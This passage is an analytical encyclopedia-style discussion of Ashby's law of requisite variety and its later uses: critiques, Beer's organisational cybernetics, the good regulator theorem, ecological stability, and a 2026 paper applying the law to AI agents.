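Ashby relaxes the condition by letting each outcome occur k times in a column. One outcome can then serve up to kc rows, and the law becomes

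V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − log k − V(regulator).

The term log k is the variety that the surroundings or a passive defence, such as a tortoise's shell, absorbs without a change of response.

### Raindrops and rocks

Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, object that Ashby's law of requisite variety ignores scale. Specifying the state of a falling raindrop may take as much information as specifying that of a falling rock, but a person can ignore the raindrop. Air molecules hit people constantly, and only their collective effects, such as high winds, call for a response. Allen and colleagues say that in Ashby's examples each action of the environment requires its own reaction. They want a more general law that matches larger responses to larger changes.

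The objection doesn't refute the theorem. If raindrops leave a person unharmed whatever the person does, the same outcome fills many rows of a column, and the original law doesn't apply to such a table. Ashby allowed for this with the term log k, and his examples of passive defence include a seal's blubber and a tree's bark. The theorem is about which arrangements are possible in a table, and he says it "owes nothing to experiment".

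The objection limits how the law can be used. Suppose a walker faces 990 possible raindrops, all harmless, and ten possible rocks. Each rock needs its own sidestep, and each wrong sidestep brings a different injury. Someone who forgets the no-repeats condition will conclude that the walker needs 1,000 responses to stay unharmed. The relaxed formula, with k set to the largest number of repeats in any column, gives only two. The correct number is ten, which the original law gives when applied to the rocks alone. But whoever applies it must already know which differences matter, and Allen and colleagues are right that a bare count of states does not contain this knowledge.

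### Anticipation and error

In the game, the regulator sees the disturbance before it takes effect. A mouse that runs for its hole when it sees a cat regulates in this way. The thermostat on a water bath can't, because it can't detect that somebody is about to put in a cold flask. It reacts only once the temperature has begun to fall. Ashby calls this regulation by error. The body's response to thin air at high altitude is another example, since the lack of oxygen itself causes the body to make more red blood cells.

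A regulator that works by error is limited because its information about the disturbance arrives through the variable it is meant to keep constant. If it succeeded completely, that variable would carry no information and the regulator would have nothing to act on, so regulation by error can't be perfect. It can still be very good, because a small deviation may be enough to trigger a correction. In a gas-heated incubator, for instance, a capsule swells as the temperature rises and cuts down the flame. An advantage of the method is that it works without information about the cause of the error. A thermostat responds to a drop in water temperature whether a flask or a draught caused it. Shivering can be set off by a fall in body temperature or, before any fall, by the sight of something that will bring cold.

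Regulation by error can even use random movement. In the children's game "Hot or Cold?", a blindfolded player wanders about and eventually finds a hidden object, while another player calls out whether the wanderer is getting nearer to it.

### Regulating a very large system

Ashby argues that very large systems, such as those economists and psychotherapists face, are hard to regulate because they usually bring a great variety of disturbances, not because of size itself. These disturbances come both from outside and from uncertainty about the initial state of the system's many parts. If the regulator's capacity is too small, it can be increased, or people can accept a lower standard of regulation. When neither is possible, regulation can succeed only if some constraint connects the disturbances, so that they vary less than they seem to.

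Ashby concentrates on disturbances that repeat. Suppose a draught, sunshine or a cold object may affect a water bath, and 400 such events occur in a year. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, each with its own correct sequence of responses, but a bath that responds correctly to each of the three events can handle every sequence.

Ashby presents the repetition of disturbances as a case of constraint, but it differs from a connection between them. If sunshine always followed a draught, fewer sequences could occur and the bath would have less to regulate against. Repetition alone leaves all 3⁴⁰⁰ sequences possible, so the bath still has to produce 3⁴⁰⁰ sequences of responses, as the law of requisite variety requires. Repetition does simplify the design, because the builder has to specify only three responses.

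### Amplifying regulation and intelligence

In the last chapter, Ashby treats designing a machine as selecting one from the possible machines, and the amount of selection can be measured in bits. Selection can be done in stages and shared. For example, a husband might decide that a new car must cost less than £1,000 and leave the rest of the choice to his wife, who might narrow it to two models and toss a coin.

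A small act of selection can therefore lead to a much larger one. In Ashby's example, the temperature of a water bath needs correcting 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a one-bit choice between heating and cooling, so the year requires 36,500 bits of selection. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, its owner has amplified selection about 36 times. Ashby compares this to a crane, which lifts a load with energy that does not come from the driver. Likewise, the thermostat gets its information about each temperature change from the bath, not from the designer.

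This weakens one of Ashby's illustrations of requisite variety. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he added that the statement would have to be tested in the future. That may be a fair limit on what one man could regulate directly, but a dictator can choose officials who regulate on his behalf, much as twenty mechanics in the book's last chapter keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature by looking after the air-conditioners.

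Ashby then moves from regulation to intelligence. Problem-solving, he writes, is "largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection". Someone solving a puzzle may have to select one number out of all possible numbers, and a child taking an intelligence test has to select the right word out of all words. A talking Black Box that kept giving correct answers to difficult problems would show the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence. Since selection can be amplified, he concludes that intellectual power can be too. He gives the brain as an existing example. Genes build some basic regulators, and these shape the cortex using information from the environment, until the adult can regulate far more than the genes could have specified. He admits that these final chapters are somewhat speculative.

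The premise is true in a weak sense, since almost any answer can be described as a choice from some set. But the amount of selection depends on the set. In one exercise, the reader calculates how much design goes into a penny stamp. The amount is about 50,000 bits if the stamp is treated as 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, but only 1.6 bits if the Queen picks it from three submitted designs. Somebody had to produce those three designs, and in many problems most of the work is finding a short list of candidates.

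The number of bits selected also doesn't measure how hard the selection is. Multiplying two 50-digit primes selects a number of about 100 digits, or some 330 bits. Recovering the primes from their product is far harder, though it takes only about half as much selection, since finding one prime gives the other. The thermostat's 36-fold gain comes from a great many easy selections, so it is no evidence that a machine could make one selection too hard for its designer, a claim the brain supports better.

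Ashby also considers how long selection takes. He imagines searching for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would be hopeless, but someone who could ask each second which half of the remaining atoms contained it would finish in just over four minutes. He then considers a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values. A designer who can judge each input separately needs at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials, while one who can tell only whether all 50 are right may have to search about 10⁷⁰ settings. Ashby thinks most systems on earth do divide into parts in this way. If a problem doesn't, and gives no other clue on the way to the answer, describing it as a matter of selection doesn't help solve it.

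Judging what is "appropriate" also requires a standard, and throughout the book Ashby assumes that the goal comes from outside. A random source can supply candidates, but something has to detect the right one, as the relay does in the homeostat. His argument is therefore strongest for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, and where partial success can be detected. For such problems, a designer may be able to build a machine that finds answers the designer could not.

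## Reviews, free copies online and later use of the book

Most early reviewers liked the book, particularly its clear explanations and its exercises. Two of them, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter and the physicist Donald MacKay, knew Ashby and belonged to the Ratio Club, a British discussion group on cybernetics that he had helped to found, according to the University of Illinois Archives. Walter, whom Ashby had thanked for "much helpful criticism" in the preface to *Design for a Brain*, praised the book in the *British Medical Journal* in 1957. MacKay reviewed it in *Nature* the same year, under the title "Variations on a Cybernetic Theme". He called the treatment of the decay of variety "particularly illuminating" and admired how clearly Ashby distinguished his own use of words such as "system" and "model" from other people's.

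The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the book a mixed review in *Operations Research* in 1957. Ullmann (1965), reviewing it for the *Mathematical Gazette*, objected to philosophical claims in an otherwise mathematically rigorous text.

MacKay and the physicist Jerome Rothstein, who wrote in the *Scientific Monthly*, complained that Ashby had renamed existing concepts. Critics cited his use of "components with independence" for degrees of freedom, "decaying variety" for entropy, and "transmission of variety" for transmission of information.

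The first example is the weakest, because Ashby also uses the standard term, "degrees of freedom", and the new phrase is part of his definition of it. He explains that the three lamps of a traffic light have the same variety as two lamps that vary independently, and therefore have two degrees of freedom.

The second isn't a renaming, because entropy depends on how probable each state is, while variety only counts the states. A fire alarm that rings on one day in a hundred has two states and so a variety of 1 bit, but its entropy is only about 0.08 bits a day. The two measures agree only when all the states are equally likely. The word "entropy" could also have misled the physiologists and psychologists Ashby was writing for. They might have known from physics that the entropy of an isolated system never falls, whereas the variety of a machine without input never rises.

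The complaint is stronger for readers who went on to other books, since they had to learn a second vocabulary. Ashby did prepare them by introducing entropy under its usual name in Part Two, and he promises in the preface that this part will lead readers to Shannon's own work. "Variety" was a sensible word for beginners who could count but knew no probability theory. However, it already has an everyday meaning, and some later users went back to using it in that sense.

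### Editions and free copies

The book was quickly translated into several languages. Asaro's *Bibliography*, a list of Ashby's publications compiled in 1999, includes Russian and French editions from 1957, a Spanish one from 1958, and Czech, Polish and Hungarian ones from 1959. German followed in 1965, and Bulgarian and Italian in 1966. *W. Ross Ashby*, a post by dusan (2009) on the website Monoskop, also lists a Portuguese translation from 1970. The British publisher Methuen issued a paperback in 1964 at 12s. 6d., with the text unchanged.

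Principia Cybernetica, a project to make cybernetics and systems thinking better known, published the first authorised free online edition in 1999. It was republishing books in the field because many were out of print and hard to find, and it described Ashby's as "still the only real textbook on cybernetics and systems". Three trustees of Ashby's estate, Jill Ashby, Sally Bannister and Ruth Pettit, gave permission. The notice in the file lets anyone copy and distribute the text for non-profit educational and research purposes, provided the copyright statement stays with it.

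Two more sources of free copies appeared in 2008. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, which the family had promised at the close of a centenary conference in March 2004, links to a PDF of the textbook in its bibliography. The archive also reproduces the 7,189 numbered pages of Ashby's journal, whose originals the family had given to the British Library in 2003. On 11 April 2008, the Internet Archive added a scan of the 1956 American edition. The scanned copy came from the library of the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and was a gift from the publisher, Wiley, according to its bookplate.

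The free copies carry conflicting statements about copyright. The 1999 edition names the estate as the copyright holder. The record for the Ashby scan lists "no known copyright restrictions", which means that the institution that scanned it knew of none, not that the owner had granted a licence. In Britain, copyright normally lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Ashby died in 1972, so the book should stay in copyright there until the end of 2042.

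### Stafford Beer and organisations

Starr (1957) reviewed the book for the journal *Management Science* within about a year of its publication. The British management consultant Stafford Beer went further, turning its concept of requisite variety into a way of designing organisations.

Beer kept Ashby's definition of variety as the number of possible states. He argued that a manager can never match the variety of a factory or a market directly. An organisation must therefore reduce the variety that reaches the manager, which Beer called attenuation, and increase the variety of the manager's responses, which he called amplification.

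Suppose a firm has twenty departments, each either on time or late. The firm has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million, which is a variety of 20 bits. A report that gives only the number of late departments has 21 possible values, or about 4.4 bits. If each department head can deal with a delay in that department, the heads together supply 20 bits of response that the manager could not. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), Beer repeated this division of labour at several levels. Operating units regulate themselves, and other parts of the organisation co-ordinate them, allocate resources, watch the outside world and set policy. Each unit contains the same structure. Beer tried to apply the scheme to Chile's nationalised industries in Project Cybersyn, which ended with the military coup of 1973.

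Turning the theorem into a design method left out some of Ashby's conditions. Attenuation is safe only when the states it merges call for the same response, and counting bits cannot establish that. For example, a report that says only that one department is late does not distinguish the canteen from the boiler house, which may need different responses. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer also proposed that the varieties of management, operations and environment tend to become equal. This is an empirical claim about how organisations behave. Ashby's law gives only a minimum for the variety of outcomes and does not imply that anything moves towards it.

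Other writers kept the law's comparison of numbers but overstated the law by dropping the condition that no outcome repeats within a column. In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), the historian Andrew Pickering writes that if the environment can take on 25 states, the regulator had better be able to take on at least 25 as well. The Psych Safety site's summary of Ashby's book likewise says there must be at least as many distinct responses as the situation has states.

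### The good regulator theorem

Ashby moved to the University of Illinois in the early 1960s and worked there with the engineer Roger Conant. In 1970 they published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of the System". In it they use the textbook's game between a regulator and a disturbance, but ask what form the best regulator must take rather than how well it can perform.

Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which the best regulator minimizes. Suppose that in one state of the system a regulator sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes b. If it always produced whichever was more common overall, the outcomes would become more predictable and their entropy would fall. For example, in a game with three equally likely states, a regulator might produce a in the first two and toss a coin between a and b in the third. The entropy of its outcomes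 is about 0.65 bits, and always choosing a would reduce it to zero. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but the simplest regulator uses just one of them. The state of the system then determines its response, which is the sense in which Conant and Ashby call the regulator a "model" of the system.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. In Ashby's table with repeated outcomes, the simplest kind of regulator dealt with four disturbances by always playing γ, so it never needed to detect the disturbance. This regulator still counts as a model under the theorem, because a rule may assign the same response to every state.

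The paper's abstract contains the stronger claim that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system. But the regulator that always plays γ merges all the states, so it isn't isomorphic with the system in the textbook's sense, and the proof doesn't cover how the system moves from one state to another. A regulator that meets the theorem's conditions may therefore be unable to predict anything.

Using entropy causes another difficulty, because it measures how predictable the outcomes are, not whether they are good. A thermostat that reliably froze the water bath would get a perfect score. In the textbook, Ashby had avoided this problem by defining success by a set of acceptable outcomes.

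According to the abstract, quoted in part on the web page *W. Ross Ashby*, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, insofar as it is a successful and efficient regulator. Brains may well learn this way, but the theorem gives little support for the claim, because it describes a finished regulator that is both optimal and as simple as possible, and does not cover learning.

Mick Ashby has since used both the theorem and the law of requisite variety in research on "ethical regulators". The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive published a page on this research in 2022. The research adds requirements such as truthfulness, ethics and transparency. Neither the theorem nor the law implies these, so they need separate arguments.

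### Complexity research

According to the introduction that dusan reposted, the "complex adaptive systems" approach reached very similar conclusions to Ashby's decades after him. This similarity doesn't show that the later researchers had read the textbook, and where Ashby's influence is known, it often came through his other work. In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025), a page of notes on Ashby's ideas, Cosma Shalizi names *Design for a Brain* as one of the inspirations for *The Origins of Order* by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman's randomly wired networks of simple elements are much like the boxes that Ashby's experimenter wires by drawing cards, but Shalizi does not trace the networks to that passage.

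A clearer case begins with a short paper in *Nature* in 1970 by Mark Gardner and Ashby. It took up a problem close to the textbook's discussion of very large systems: if many parts, each stable by itself, are joined at random, how likely is the whole to be stable? Their computer trials showed that the chance fell sharply once the proportion of connected pairs passed a critical level. Two years later Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, gave a formula for large systems. Let n be the number of species, C the proportion of possible interactions that are present, and s their typical strength, measured against the rate at which each species recovers by itself. The system is almost certainly stable if

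s√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. With 100 species and a tenth of the interactions present, s must stay below about 0.32. With 1,000 species it must stay below 0.1. The result challenged a common belief among ecologists that richer communities are more stable. May kept the random wiring and replaced the computer trials with mathematics. The formula covers only interactions drawn at random, and those in a real food web are not.

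In a 1962 essay, Ashby used the textbook's definitions to argue that, strictly speaking, no machine organises itself. He defined a machine's organisation as the rule that leads from each state to the next. The four-state machine R changes its rule when someone turns the switch from 1 to 2, but that change comes from outside the machine. If whoever turns the switch counts as part of the system, the result is one larger machine whose rule never changes. The argument is valid for that definition of organisation, though Shalizi doubts that most people use the term that way. It also doesn't rule out studying how ordered patterns form under a fixed rule.

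### Requisite variety and AI agents

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (May 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues proposed "agent cybernetics" as a scientific basis for AI agents. These agents are programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, and reads the result. The paper matches six ideas from cybernetics, including requisite variety, to six principles for designing agents.

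Wang and colleagues define variety as Ashby did. In their version of the law, complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment, again without the no-repeats condition. An agent told to add a line to the end of a log file can use the same command whatever the file already contains, so a million possible files may need only one response.

For agents, the paper distinguishes the variety of what an agent can do, V(O), from the variety of its internal states, V(I). With V(W) for the variety of the environment, the principle is

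min(V(O), V(I)) ≥ V(W).

The distinction is useful because an agent can't respond differently to two situations it can't tell apart. Wang and colleagues say they derive their principles from the classical laws, but they argue for this one by analogy, without a proof.

A correct version does follow from Ashby's entropy argument. Let D be the disturbance, M the agent's internal state, R its response and E the outcome. If the agent learns about D only through M, its response cannot carry more information about D than M does. Ashby's inequality then becomes

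H(E) ≥ H(D) − min(H(M), H(R)).

Holding the outcome to a single value therefore requires both M and R to have at least as much entropy as the disturbance. But this requirement still depends on Ashby's condition that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which many tasks, including the log file, don't meet.

In the practical part of the paper, Wang and colleagues use "variety" to mean a range of different kinds of tool rather than a count of possibilities. They say that a coding agent with only text-editing tools has too little variety to deal with build systems or software dependencies. Such an agent still has an enormous number of possible outputs, since a file of 1,000 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, has a variety of 6,000 bits. The agent fails because none of those texts installs a missing package, and adding another 6,000 bits of text would not help.

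The paper also presents teams of agents as redundancy achieved through variety, and gives majority voting as a possible example. Choosing the most common of one model's many answers to a question may make the right answer more likely, but the result is always an answer the model could have given in a single attempt.

The paper uses the vocabulary of requisite variety but does not derive a new result from it. It lists insufficient variety among the ways coding agents fail, but none of its three recommendations for such agents cites the law. One recommendation, based on the principle of feedback, is to reject any edit that follows a failed test unless the agent has first diagnosed the failure. Developers can check whether this rule helps by comparing agents that follow it with agents that don't.
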